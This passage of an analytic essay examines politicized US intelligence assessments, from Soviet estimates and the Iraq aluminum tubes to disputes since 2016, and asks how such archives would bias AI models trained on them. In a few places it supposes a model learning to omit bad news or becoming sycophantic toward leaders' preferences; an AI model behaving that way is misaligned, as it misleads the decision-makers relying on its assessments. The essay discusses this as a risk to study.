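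A few months later, Helms removed a paragraph from the annual estimate after a Pentagon official told him that it contradicted the defense secretary's public position. In that paragraph, the drafters had judged it highly unlikely that Moscow would seek the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike. The State Department's intelligence bureau restored the passage as a dissenting footnote, as the Senate's Church Committee recorded in 1976. In the archive, the drafters' judgment therefore looks like one department's minority opinion, and a developer who trained only on main texts would lose it.

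In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts use the intelligence agencies' classified material to write a competing assessment of the Soviet Union. The panel on Soviet objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. It argued that the agencies had counted weapons and neglected Soviet intentions, which it considered far more aggressive than the agencies did. When it found no evidence of an advanced Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the system might exist in secret. Its forecasts of the numbers of some weapons, such as the Backfire bomber, proved much too high. A Senate review in 1978 criticized the selection of panelists who shared one point of view.

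*Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) counts the pressure on Soviet estimates under both Nixon and Ford as politicization. It is less clear how far that pressure changed later estimates. A 1989 CIA review found that the agencies had overestimated the pace of Soviet strategic modernization from 1974 onward, two years before Team B. Analysts also had reason to correct upward without being told to, because they had underestimated Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s. A model trained on these estimates would learn to overstate Soviet programs, and no single document would stand out as the source.

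### From a purchase order to a key judgment

The case of the aluminum tubes that Iraq tried to buy in 2001 can be examined closely because investigators reconstructed nearly every step. Iraq wanted 60,000 tubes of a strong alloy, each 81 millimeters wide and 900 long. They might serve as rocket casings or as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope used in bombs. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) traces the argument through the agencies' own papers. The table also includes the public white paper.

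| Date | Document | Judgment on the tubes |
|---|---|---|
| April 10, 2001 | CIA brief | They have little use except in uranium enrichment |
| April 11, 2001 | Energy Department paper | Centrifuges are possible, but conventional weapons are more likely |
| May 9, 2001 | Energy Department paper | Iraq has bought similar tubes before, for rockets |
| July 2, 2001 | CIA assessment | The dimensions match a 1950s centrifuge and far exceed what rockets need |
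| August 2, 2001 | Defense Intelligence Agency paper | The CIA's case is "very compelling" |
| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Most agencies see "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment effort; the Energy Department thinks the tubes are probably for something else |
| October 2002 | Public white paper | Most specialists think the tubes are for centrifuges, but some think they are for conventional weapons |
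| March 7, 2003 | UN nuclear inspectors' report | No evidence of any use except rockets |

The tubes did not match the 1950s design. Their walls were more than three times as thick, and they were more than twice as long. The August paper nevertheless repeated a CIA figure of 2.8 millimeters for the thickness of the old centrifuge's walls, which were under 1 millimeter thick. Between July 2001 and July 2002, the CIA issued at least nine more reports on the tubes without adding evidence for its conclusion, and it restricted most of them to senior policymakers. Energy Department analysts, who could have challenged the restricted reports, never saw them.

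In September 2002, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal kind of interagency assessment. Its majority view of the tubes came from a CIA paper written that month. It also cited the Army's experts on ground weapons, who thought the tubes very unlikely to be rocket casings. The Army center's Iraq analyst later told Senate staff that he had read none of the Energy Department's work and had not known the specifications of the Medusa, an Italian rocket that Iraq was copying. The Medusa used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions.

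Much of the case came from one CIA centrifuge analyst whose work others found persuasive, an example of source deference between institutions, so "most agencies" suggests more independent agreement than there was. The Energy Department, which had the government's nuclear laboratories behind it, was right about the tubes but agreed for other reasons that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected that broader judgment.

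UN inspectors eventually learned why Iraq had asked for unusually precise tubes, a request the CIA had treated as a sign of nuclear use. An Iraqi engineer explained that his ministry wanted better rockets without significant changes to the design, and that he could improve little except the precision of the tubes. The inspectors matched his account to records of approvals and purchase requests.

If a developer used the estimate as a target text, training would reward a model for writing "compelling evidence" after reading about an ambiguous purchase. Including the dissents would help if each one stayed with the claim it contested. But the State Department's objection to the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa ended up by accident in the section on tubes. Software that divided the document into passages could retrieve the uranium claim without the objection.

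Corrections can also be missing from intelligence records. In a June 2003 memorandum, the CIA told its director that it no longer believed there was enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad, but it did not distribute the memorandum to other agencies. When the Senate Intelligence Committee issued its report a year later, no agency had published a correction outside its own organization. An archive of distributed assessments from those years would contain the original claim several times without the retraction.

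### What the Iraq inquiries could see

Besides the Senate committee, three official inquiries examined the prewar intelligence. Lord Butler led a British review that reported in 2004. President Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, which reported in 2005. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into Britain's part in the war reported in 2016.

| Inquiry | Question | Access | Finding on pressure |
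|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, 2004 | Were the US judgments reasonable, and did anyone influence them? | More than 30,000 pages and 200 interviews, but not the President's Daily Briefs | No evidence that pressure caused the exaggeration |
| Butler, 2004 | How good was British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, and how did the government use it? | Secret reporting and the assessments based on it | No deliberate distortion, but a public dossier that left out important limits |
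| Silberman-Robb, 2005 | Why were US agencies wrong? | Classified records, including articles from the daily briefs | No analyst changed a judgment under pressure, though the climate discouraged skepticism |
| Chilcot, 2016 | How did Britain go to war, and what followed? | Government papers, including Tony Blair's notes to Bush | Unjustified certainty, but no improper influence by Blair's office on the dossier's text |

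The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the estimate's major judgments overstated the underlying reporting or were not supported by it. For example, the estimate stated that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons, when the evidence showed only that it might have kept some. The committee blamed a collective presumption that Iraq's programs were active and growing, which led analysts to read ambiguous purchases as weapons work and discount contrary evidence. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active programs, but many analysts did not consider this significant.

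According to OnTheIssues, which reproduces its conclusions, the committee also found no evidence that Vice President Cheney's visits to the CIA were attempts to pressure analysts or that participants perceived them that way. But the White House had refused to release the daily briefs, and the CIA said that its first report on the tubes had appeared in one of them. The Silberman-Robb commission, which did read such items, found them, if anything, more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate, with eye-catching headlines and constant repetition. An agency that trained an AI decision aid on the president's briefs because it regarded them as its best writing could be choosing some of its least careful assessments.

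The British inquiries found more fault with the changes made between the secret assessment and the public one. The Butler review also examined the aluminum tubes. British analysts had noted that the tubes would need substantial re-engineering before they could work in a centrifuge, but the government's dossier omitted this.

### Pressure or inherited assumptions

There is good support for the American inquiries' explanation. Iraq had hidden weapons programs before 1991, lied about them afterwards, and made more nuclear progress than the agencies had expected. The agencies then relied heavily on UN inspectors. After the inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had only satellite images and fragmentary reports from people no longer in the country. Analysts expected Iraq to resume its work and looked for signs that it had. All of this could have happened without pressure from the Bush administration,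 and the CIA made its first claim about the tubes five months before the attacks of September 11.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied misperception, noted in a 2006 article on the Iraq reports that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, although their governments had no reason to want that answer. He thought better analysis would have made the estimate less certain but probably would not have reversed it. Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence failure, similarly judged that the conclusion was a reasonable guess from Iraq's past behavior, and that the serious mistake was to hide how little recent evidence supported it.

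Critics of the inquiries doubt that asking analysts about political pressure is a good way to detect it. Rovner argues that leaders who commit to a controversial policy need intelligence agencies to support it in public, because people assume the agencies know things that others do not. He adds that leaders may press for this support through tacit signals alone. Paul Pillar, who was the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, has described repeated requests for material that would strengthen the case for war. Analysts could adjust their judgments to suit such requests without noticing, and then truthfully deny that anyone had pressured them. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the assessments with what UN inspectors had found and judged the pressure on analysts "unusually intense".

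The critics' best evidence is the history of the nuclear judgment. From 1997 to 2000, intelligence agencies consistently wrote in joint papers that Iraq did not appear to have restarted its nuclear weapons program. In December 2001 they noted "possible preparation" for renewed enrichment. In October 2002, with Congress about to vote on the use of force, they asserted for the first time that Iraq had begun rebuilding the program soon after inspectors left in 1998. They had no direct reporting that Saddam Hussein had decided to rebuild it.

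But the tube purchases were new evidence too, and the agencies had misread them well before the vote. The estimate was also rushed. According to Warner, officials assembled it in 21 days, largely from twelve earlier papers. One CIA analyst told Senate staff that "we couldn't argue with what was said", because the analysts had already written it elsewhere. Haste and copying could have turned a tentative judgment into a firm one without any signal from the White House.

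Inherited assumptions probably explain why analysts believed in the chemical and biological weapons, which the agencies had suspected for years. Pressure more plausibly explains the estimate's confidence, especially about the nuclear program. Even Jervis thought the political atmosphere had encouraged excessive certainty, so he and the critics disagree less than the public argument suggests. The surviving documents do not show how much each cause contributed to that certainty.

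### Why the cause matters for training

An inherited assumption affects every assessment of a subject, whoever is in office, while pressure tends to affect those written around a particular decision. The earlier formula for a report can include both:

r = q(x) + a(x) + b(x)·c

The first and last terms are still the honest probability and the effect of leaders' commitment. The new term, a(x), is the amount an inherited assumption adds whether or not leaders are committed.

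Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, the assumption adds 30 points, and leaders' commitment adds another 20. Analysts then report 60% in ordinary times and 80% when leaders want a "yes". If the two situations are equally common, a model whose training data doesn't record leaders' commitment learns to estimate 70%. If an agency deleted every assessment written while leaders were committed and retrained the model, its estimate would fall to 60%, still twice what the evidence supports.

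Comparing assessments from the two periods would reveal the 20 points but not the 30, because both periods share the assumption. Dissents cannot expose an error that every agency shares. Two departments objected on the tubes, but the vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council told Senate staff that outside reviewers would have been an "amen chorus" on whether Iraq had any banned weapons at all.

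The two causes would also produce different faults in a model. Inherited assumptions would give it a skewed institutional prior, while pressure could make it sycophantic if its training inputs showed what leaders wanted.

One cause can turn into the other. Rovner argues that pressure commits analysts to a conclusion and makes it harder for them to learn from new information. If later analysts copy a slanted judgment into their own papers, just as the 2002 estimate repeated earlier judgments, a distortion that began with one decision becomes an assumption for the next. Removing the original document from the training set would then leave in the later papers that repeat its judgment.

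### Omissions and self-censorship

Self-censorship is hard to investigate because an analyst who leaves out a sentence may leave no order, objection or earlier draft behind. Curlee's case is unusual because she saw the deletion happen and later wrote about it. In Baghdad in March 2005, a general who was due to speak to the president within the hour deleted her graph of rising attacks. She writes that with his edits, "minimal progress became progress".

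Her account is the only one, and she published it 21 years later. If the command filed only the printed version, the briefing in its archive shows no sign that anything is missing. A model fine-tuned with the reports of attacks as input and the edited briefing as the target might learn to leave out bad news. But an auditor could use the same pairing to search for important facts that appear in the raw reporting and are missing from the finished product. That check would fail if the archive held only the briefing.

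The Pentagon paid the RAND Corporation, a research organization, to study relations between policymakers and intelligence agencies. The resulting report, *Has Trust in the U.S. Intelligence Community Eroded?* (Dictus, Shokh and colleagues, 2024), drew on interviews with nearly a dozen current and former officials, some of them anonymous. According to The Intercept, it found that policymakers most often introduce bias to minimize the appearance of dissent, while agencies tend to introduce it by censoring themselves. Many of the report's examples come from the first Trump administration, where one former official described a "culture of fear". Others date from the Obama years. John Gentry, a former defense analyst, recalled superiors telling analysts to avoid terms that might prompt criticism of administration policy. He also described "politicization by omission", in which analysts left out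 subjects whose results might displease their bosses.

The study also cites a 2015 survey at Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, in which more than 65% of respondents believed their analysis had been suppressed or distorted. The figure is hard to use as a measure of politicization because the reasons included editorial disagreements and conflicts with established analytic positions as well as politics, and some of the editing may have been justified, such as cutting a weak argument.

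Verdict's *Who Trusts the Intelligence Community* (2024), a commentary on the report, calls it an adequate primer on how intelligence gets distorted but criticizes it for not answering its own question of whether trust had changed over time. The small sample is a more serious limitation for training data. A dozen interviews can establish that officials soften their judgments and explain why, but a developer can't use them to estimate what share of an archive is affected.

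### What inquiries leave out

Governments seldom investigate assessments that proved correct. Analysts' habit of treating ambiguous purchases as evidence of weapons work led to serious errors about Iraq, but it may also have produced correct warnings about other countries, and governments would not have set up commissions to study those. Inquiries therefore cannot show how often politicization occurs or how often an analytic habit misleads. If an agency excluded from its training data only the documents that inquiries had criticized, it would keep politicized assessments that happened to be right or that nobody checked.

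Investigators also know how events turned out. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff tried to set aside postwar discoveries until they had finished examining the prewar reporting, and the committee acknowledged in its report that careful analysis can be wrong and careless analysis right. Even so, knowing that nobody has found any centrifuges makes it easier to accept the explanation that the tubes were for rockets.

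These accounts come from people with interests of their own. Ford was a CIA officer, and the CIA published his history, which rates the agency's troop estimates well above the military's. The Senate committee's members agreed to postpone the question of whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence, and three senior Democrats complained in an appendix that the report did not fully explain the pressure on analysts. Warner, a Defense Department historian, suggests that critics of the war may have requested the 2002 estimate partly to use it against the president, though, as he concedes, the senators' upcoming vote was reason enough to ask for it.

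Inquiries can contribute to the next error. The discovery after the 1991 Gulf War that analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program became a reason to assume the worst about Iraq in 2002. In 2007 the agencies judged that Iran had halted its work on nuclear weapons, and President Bush wondered whether they were trying so hard to avoid another Iraq that they had underestimated Iran. If analysts overcorrect like this, the slant in an archive changes direction over time. A model trained on the years after one failure would reproduce that period's caution or alarm in cases where the opposite mistake was more likely.

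## Disputes since 2016 over which assessments were politicized

Investigators of the Vietnam and Iraq assessments agreed on which documents were flawed. Since 2016, however, people who have run US intelligence agencies have accused one another of politicizing the same documents, and both sides cite ICD 203. A developer who wanted to keep politicized records out of a training set would have to decide whose judgments to use.

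### The judgment that Putin "aspired" to help Trump

On December 6, 2016, President Obama ordered an assessment of Russian interference in that year's election. The agencies finished the most highly classified version on December 30 and released a public one in January 2017. They concluded that Vladimir Putin wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton, and that he "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The dispute is mostly about the "aspired" judgment, in which the CIA and FBI had high confidence and the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence.

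In May 2025 John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, asked the agency's analysts to examine how their predecessors had prepared the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference. Their report, CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference*, describes a rushed process. Analysts wrote the draft in under a week, and other agencies got less than two days to review it. One business day before the only coordination meeting, then CIA director John Brennan told the workforce that he, the FBI director and the director of national intelligence already agreed on the "scope, nature, and intent" of the interference. Agency heads excluded the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau from the work.

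The reviewers thought the "aspired" judgment deserved only moderate confidence because it relied mainly on one highly classified report. The assessment also left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. At the FBI's insistence, agency heads attached a summary of the Steele dossier, a collection of unsubstantiated claims about Trump and Russia. The main text referred to the summary as support for the judgment. The two CIA officials in charge of Russia objected to the dossier and asked Brennan to drop the judgment as weak and unnecessary.

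The same reviewers called the assessment as a whole defensible. It cited 173 intelligence reports, and the reviewers rated its treatment of sources, gaps and confidence levels above that of most interagency assessments. When they checked the raw intelligence behind the key report, they found that it best supported the assessment's reading of an ambiguous clause. Officers who had worked on the draft consistently said they had felt no pressure to reach a particular conclusion.

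Ratcliffe went further than his reviewers, alleging that former officials had manipulated intelligence and silenced dissent to "get Trump", according to WKMS's *CIA reviews report on Russian interference in the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2025). The assessment's principal author, now retired, denies any interference from above on the Russia findings and calls the affair "100 percent a political move" (Wiggins, 2025). In 2020, a bipartisan Senate panel finished three years of work on Russian interference, according to WORLD's *CIA flags issues with 2016 Russian election interference probe*. Curlee accepts that the 2025 reviewers found real problems, but writes that the Senate Intelligence Committee had reached conclusive, positive judgments about the assessment. Marco Rubio, later Trump's secretary of state, was among the senators who endorsed it.

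The reviewers worked for Ratcliffe, so their findings that didn't suit him are especially credible. Their criticisms suited him, but several rest on emails written in 2016. The reviewers and the senators could both be right, since an assessment can be sound overall and overconfident on one point. Deleting the whole document from the training data would cause a model to lose two well-supported judgments about Putin's aims, while keeping it unchanged would teach the model to express high confidence based on a single report.

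### Opposite slants in the 2020 election reporting

In late 2020, analysts complained about how the intelligence agencies were handling Russian and Chinese threats to that year's election. Barry Zulauf, the agencies' ombudsman for analytic objectivity, investigated and reported to Congress in January 2021 that he had found problems on both sides.

Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, disagreed with the analysts' conclusions about China and insisted on adding material to an assessment. According to DCReport's *Internal Intelligence Community Report Names Grenell and Ratcliffe for ‘Politicalization’*, analysts considered the published version an "outrageous misrepresentation" of their work. But in a passage quoted by The National Pulse, Zulauf also wrote that China analysts "appeared reluctant" to have their work brought forward because they tended to disagree with the administration's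 policies. He attributed some of the difference to a less political cause, the different ways Russia and China analysts examined their targets.

Readers used the report selectively to support their own views. On the day it went to Congress, Ratcliffe cited it in a letter rejecting the majority view on China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies*. A press account reproduced by Election Law Blog treated the report as confirming widespread perceptions about how the Trump administration handled intelligence. Five years later, the headline of AllSides' *US intel hid Chinese 2020 election meddling from Trump* (2026) described the analysts' apparent reluctance as concealment.

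In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Zulauf (2021) recalls telling Ratcliffe in person that Ratcliffe and other leaders had violated the law and intelligence directives. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket when he raised the objection, but Ratcliffe sent the report out unchanged.

Zulauf defines politicization more broadly than this report does. He includes failed attempts and changes analysts make to their own work to support or oppose a policy. Under his definition, both Ratcliffe's additions and the China analysts' reluctance count as politicization. A developer who kept both in the training data could not expect the errors to cancel out, because nobody has measured how far each side moved the analysis.

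The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that officials had not followed proper procedures when they edited and distributed a report on Russian interference. According to ClearanceJobs, the acting secretary, Chad Wolf, repeatedly delayed the report and diluted it so that Russia's activity looked no worse than that of China or Iran. The department's ombudsman wrote more cautiously of a "perception" of political influence.

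The argument over China resumed on July 16, 2026, when Trump said in a televised address that Beijing had interfered in 2020 and the White House declassified a large set of raw reports. The agencies had agreed that China "did not intend to try to affect the election". Curlee points to a three-page CIA note in the release that asserts that China decided in 2018 to defeat Trump but has no date, serial number, authoring office or description of its sources. A developer collecting declassified documents in bulk could include this note along with finished assessments, although software could easily flag the missing markings.

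### The Venezuela assessment

In January 2025 the White House asked about the gang Tren de Aragua. The National Intelligence Council worked on the question for about a month and concluded in late February that Venezuela's government did not control the gang or direct its crimes in the United States. Trump nevertheless invoked the Alien Enemies Act on March 15 to deport people accused of belonging to the gang. The New York Times reported the council's conclusion five days later.

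CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* reconstructs what happened next from press reports and leaked emails. On March 24 Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the director of national intelligence (DNI), Tulsi Gabbard, told the council's chair to "rethink" the assessment. Kent argued that flooding the country with gang members was the act of a hostile nation even if Venezuela "isn't specifically tasking or enabling" them. He wanted a new version that reflected "basic common sense" by the end of the week. On April 3 he reportedly wrote that the document needed rewriting so it would not be "used against the DNI or POTUS".

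In its second memo, dated April 7, the council gave more context but reached the same conclusion. It wrote that Venezuela's leaders probably sometimes tolerated the gang and that some officials might cooperate with it for money. FBI analysts agreed with the main judgment but added that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies abroad. The analysts relied on interviews with detained migrants, whom the other agencies considered unreliable because the migrants had reasons to provide incriminating information.

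In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office, ODNI, called the Times's account of the emails "false and fabricated" and accused the two officials of politicizing intelligence themselves. CSIS finds that accusation extremely hard to believe, given their decades of service. But it also suggests that Kent's first request may have been innocent, because a month had passed, officials had interviewed more migrants, and policymakers often ask analysts to look again when they have new information. The April 3 email, if the leaked text is accurate, counts against that explanation because the reason Kent gave for rewriting was political exposure.

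Two developers with opposite views of this episode might both delete the April memo, one because Zulauf counts failed attempts at politicization and officials had tried to change the document, the other because of ODNI's accusation against its authors. Yet if the emails are genuine, the memo could be a valuable training example. With the reporting and Kent's emails as input and the memo as the target, it would be an example of analysts keeping their main judgment despite a strong preference cue.

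### The 19 withdrawn reports

On February 20, 2026, Ratcliffe ordered the CIA to retract or substantially revise 19 intelligence products. According to CIA (2026), the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had reviewed hundreds of reports from the past decade and found that these 19 fell short of analytic standards and were not independent of political considerations. Deputy Director Michael Ellis led an internal review that reached the same conclusion. Seven weeks later, Ellis announced the AI coworkers that would compare drafts against tradecraft standards.

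The Federalist's *CIA Yanks 19 Docs ‘Compromised’ By Leftist Activism* (2026) makes the fullest public case for the withdrawals. It puts the number of reports audited at 300, of which the CIA removed 17 and revised two, but notes that nobody has explained how the board selected the 300. The resulting figure of 19 out of 300, or about 6%, therefore can't be used to estimate how much of the CIA's output is slanted. Lyngaas's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026) points out that the agency released redacted versions of only three reports, one from each of the previous three presidential terms.

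| Report | President at the time | Objection in The Federalist |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, January 2015 | Obama | It advocated LGBT academic programs at universities in the region |
| Contraceptive shortages in the pandemic, July 2020 | Trump | It relied on data from family-planning and abortion-rights groups |
| Women in white extremist movements, October 2021 | Biden | It had little reporting behind it, drew on The Atlantic and treated praise of motherhood as suspect |

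Former officials told The New York Times that the three reports merely reflected the policy priorities of past administrations, according to Fox News. A retired CIA official who used to review the President's Daily Brief reaches a similar conclusion in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. He found clear judgments and cited reporting, and writes that the reports drew implications without recommending policy. His account contradicts The Federalist's reading of the 2015 report.

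*Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) defends the 2021 report as accurate. Two of the groups it discussed appeared in the first Trump administration's own counterterrorism strategy. The report also described women taking on new roles in propaganda and recruitment, and in 2025 a court sentenced Dallas Humber, who had done both for the extremist Terrorgram Collective, to 30 years in prison. Her prominent case shows that women did take on these roles, but not how common this was. The analysts acknowledged that they had "minimal reporting". Disclosing this was good practice, but it also lends some support to critics who thought the evidence too thin for a 15-page assessment.

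Some of the argument is about whether the CIA should cover these subjects. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the withdrawals and said he had been returning such reports for years because they contained "no intelligence", according to Lyngaas. A report can be irrelevant to the agency's mission and still be accurate, so removing it would change the subjects represented in a model's training data but would not necessarily improve the model's calibration.

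Critics also object to who made the decision. In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a politically appointed board should not dictate which analysis is acceptable. Stabile notes that the board's members include the former Republican congressman Devin Nunes and Katie Miller, whose husband, Stephen Miller, had requested the Venezuela assessment. The Federalist describes the board as nonpartisan. The members' backgrounds are a reason to publish the other 16 reports, but they do not show that the board misjudged those reports.

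### Iran and the analysts who were overruled

In June 2025 US forces bombed Iran's nuclear sites. A leaked preliminary assessment from the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated, with only limited confidence, that the strikes had set Iran's program back by months, not years, which contradicted the administration. Days after the strikes, Ratcliffe stated that the sites were severely damaged, according to WKMS. Both could be true, since a country can lose buildings and still recover quickly if it has kept its material and expertise. The administration later removed the agency's director, Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* suggests that the contradiction mattered more than the leak.

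The following year, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Weeks earlier, the CIA had reportedly assessed that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guard might replace him, though it treated no outcome as certain. US intelligence officials considered Israeli plans to topple the regime "detached from reality", and Ratcliffe himself reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical". During a later ceasefire, RUSI judged that the warnings about the regime's resilience appeared correct.

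Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues that the analysts didn't change their assessments under pressure and that the president overruled them. It calls the problem "permission capture", in which sound intelligence loses influence because a president prefers advisers who make action seem easier. The essay rejects the possibility that the case for regime change was contested and Trump made a reasonable choice that turned out badly, because most senior security officials had dismissed that case outright. Curlee gives a less reassuring account, in which the administration shut out, punished or ignored analysis before the war.

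In the notation used earlier, leaders' commitment c was 1, but the distortion b may have been close to zero. If so, a developer who treated every prewar assessment as suspect would discard some of the most useful examples in the archive. However, the public evidence consists largely of leaks, and officials have more reason to leak an assessment that contradicts the president than one that agrees with him. Assessments in which analysts did yield to political pressure could still be classified.

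### What surveys show about self-censorship

Staff surveys might reveal pressure that never appears in a document. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes Shane Harris's July 2026 report in The Atlantic on a survey that the CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity conducts every year. According to people familiar with the results, the number of employees worried that political influence was undermining objectivity had risen significantly since Trump returned to office. The CIA hasn't published the figures, and Harris could not establish how many people had responded to the voluntary survey. Zulauf wrote in 2021 that the agencies' surveys and evaluations showed politicization to be rare, but outsiders can't measure the change without the questions and response rates.

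Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who will chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027, described to Reuters a separate survey that Congress requires across the intelligence agencies. Himes said that in 2025 the workforce had begun to "feel very real political pressure". He also claimed there was evidence that analysts hesitate to write about controversial topics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. Himes is preparing to investigate the administration, so he is not a neutral witness, but he has read the results and is trying to declassify other internal reporting. Neither survey, as described publicly, identifies which assessments changed.

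### How verdicts and dismissals change the data

According to Hoodline's *D.C. Spy Shake-Up as CIA Yanks 17 ‘Biased’ Reports After Probe* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times, the CIA removed some of the disputed documents from its database and updated others. A training set assembled from that database now would lack the removed reports. If an updated report from 2021 kept its date but contained conclusions rewritten in 2026, a model trained on it would learn to connect the evidence available in 2021 with a judgment that analysts did not make at the time.

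The Contrarian predicts that dismissals will lead analysts to hedge more and avoid judgments likely to cause trouble. A model trained on their work might become vague about Venezuela or Iran while remaining direct about less sensitive countries. Rivalries between agencies can also leave fewer records. In 2025, amid tensions with Gabbard's office, the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which reduced the number of joint reports on subjects including Iran. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA has recently resumed work on some joint assessments. Because agencies commonly record dissents in these assessments, training data from this period would contain fewer examples of disagreement.

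The effect of a filter depends on whether it removes one kind of conclusion more often than another. Let q be the share of assessments in an archive that answer "yes" to some question, such as whether a group poses a threat. If a filter removes a fraction d₁ of the "yes" assessments and d₀ of the "no" assessments, the share of "yes" answers left for the model to learn is

f = q(1 − d₁) / [q(1 − d₁) + (1 − q)(1 − d₀)]

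Suppose an archive contains 100 honest assessments, half of them "yes" and half "no". One authority considers 40% of the "yes" assessments politicized and deletes them, leaving 30 "yes" and 50 "no", so a model trained on the archive learns a "yes" rate of 37.5%. If a rival authority deletes 40% of the "no" assessments instead, the model learns a rate of 62.5%. The original archive had no slant, but the two models end up 25 percentage points apart. Deleting 40% of both kinds would have left the rate at 50%.

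Nineteen reports are a tiny part of a decade's output, so removing them would barely affect a model's general behavior, but it could matter a great deal on a narrow subject. If the agency had only 20 assessments of a particular movement, evenly divided between "yes" and "no", deleting five of the "yes" assessments would lower their share from 50% to 33%.

An authority's verdicts would have a wider effect if developers used them to train software to find other politicized documents. A senior official told The New York Times that most of the unreleased reports concerned diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Fox News. Software trained on the 19 reports could learn to flag that subject rather than weak sourcing or excessive confidence. Software trained only on cases in which critics accuse Trump's appointees of pressuring analysts might learn to flag any assessment that supports the administration,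 including correct ones. In either case, the software would look accurate if developers tested it against more verdicts from the same authority.

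## What analytic standards require and how accurate scored forecasts are

Both sides in the disputes since 2016 appeal to ICD 203, and the CIA's planned AI coworkers would check drafts against tradecraft standards. If following those standards showed that an assessment was sound, a developer could use them to sort an archive without settling any political argument.

### The five standards and the ombuds

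The current directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), replaced a 2007 version and applies to every US intelligence agency. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine specific tradecraft standards.

The standard on political independence forbids analysts to shape an assessment to suit a particular audience, agenda or policy. Whether analysts complied depends on why they wrote what they did, and a sentence they wrote to please the White House can be identical to one they based on the evidence. A model that reads only the finished text cannot tell them apart.

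Analysts who suspect politicization can complain to the ODNI Analytic Ombuds, a senior executive who holds no other position in the office. Analysts outside ODNI must normally use their own agency's procedures first. The ombuds can open an inquiry and sets the requirements for tracking complaints. A list of the disputed assessments would help a developer, but the ombuds must keep complaints confidential, with exceptions such as serious misconduct, so that analysts can speak without fear of reprisal. The archive of finished products would therefore not show which assessments analysts had disputed.

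### Likelihood and confidence

In 1961 military planners thought the Bay of Pigs invasion had about a 30% chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. To prevent such misunderstandings, ICD 203 ties probability terms to percentages. Analysts must choose one of two sets of terms, and the directive strongly discourages mixing them.

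| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | 3% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | 12.5% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | 32.5% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | 50% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | 67.5% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | 87.5% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | 97% |

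The directive does not include the midpoints, but a developer could use them to turn words into numbers for training with little loss of accuracy. The widest steps cover 25 points, so a midpoint is at most 12.5 points from the probability the analyst had in mind. An error of that size adds only about 0.016 to the expected Brier score.

Pressure can do more damage by changing a single word. Moving from "likely" to "very likely" raises the midpoint of the probability range by 20 points, as much as leaders' commitment added in the earlier Iraq example. A reviewer could easily see the change as a matter of taste.

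Confidence is separate from likelihood and measures how good the sources and reasoning are. An analyst with excellent sources in both camps might have high confidence that a coup has an even chance of succeeding. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A developer who coded "high confidence" as a high probability would build that confusion into the training data.

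Some of the most disputed judgments, such as the one that Putin "aspired" to help Trump, have a confidence level but no likelihood. Without a likelihood, nobody could calculate a Brier score for that judgment, even if Putin's private papers became public.

### What the tradecraft standards leave in the text

| Tradecraft standard | Trace in an assessment | What a model might learn from it |
|---|---|---|
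| 1. Describe the quality of sources | Notes on a source's access, motives and possible bias | To weigh similar claims differently |
| 2. Express and explain uncertainty | Likelihood terms, confidence levels, gaps in knowledge | Which evidence goes with which probability |
| 3. Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Labeled assumptions | What a conclusion depends on |
| 4. Analyze alternatives | Rival explanations and signs that would favor them | To consider more than one answer |
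| 5. Show relevance to the customer | Implications for US policy | What the reader cares about, which may be a preference cue |
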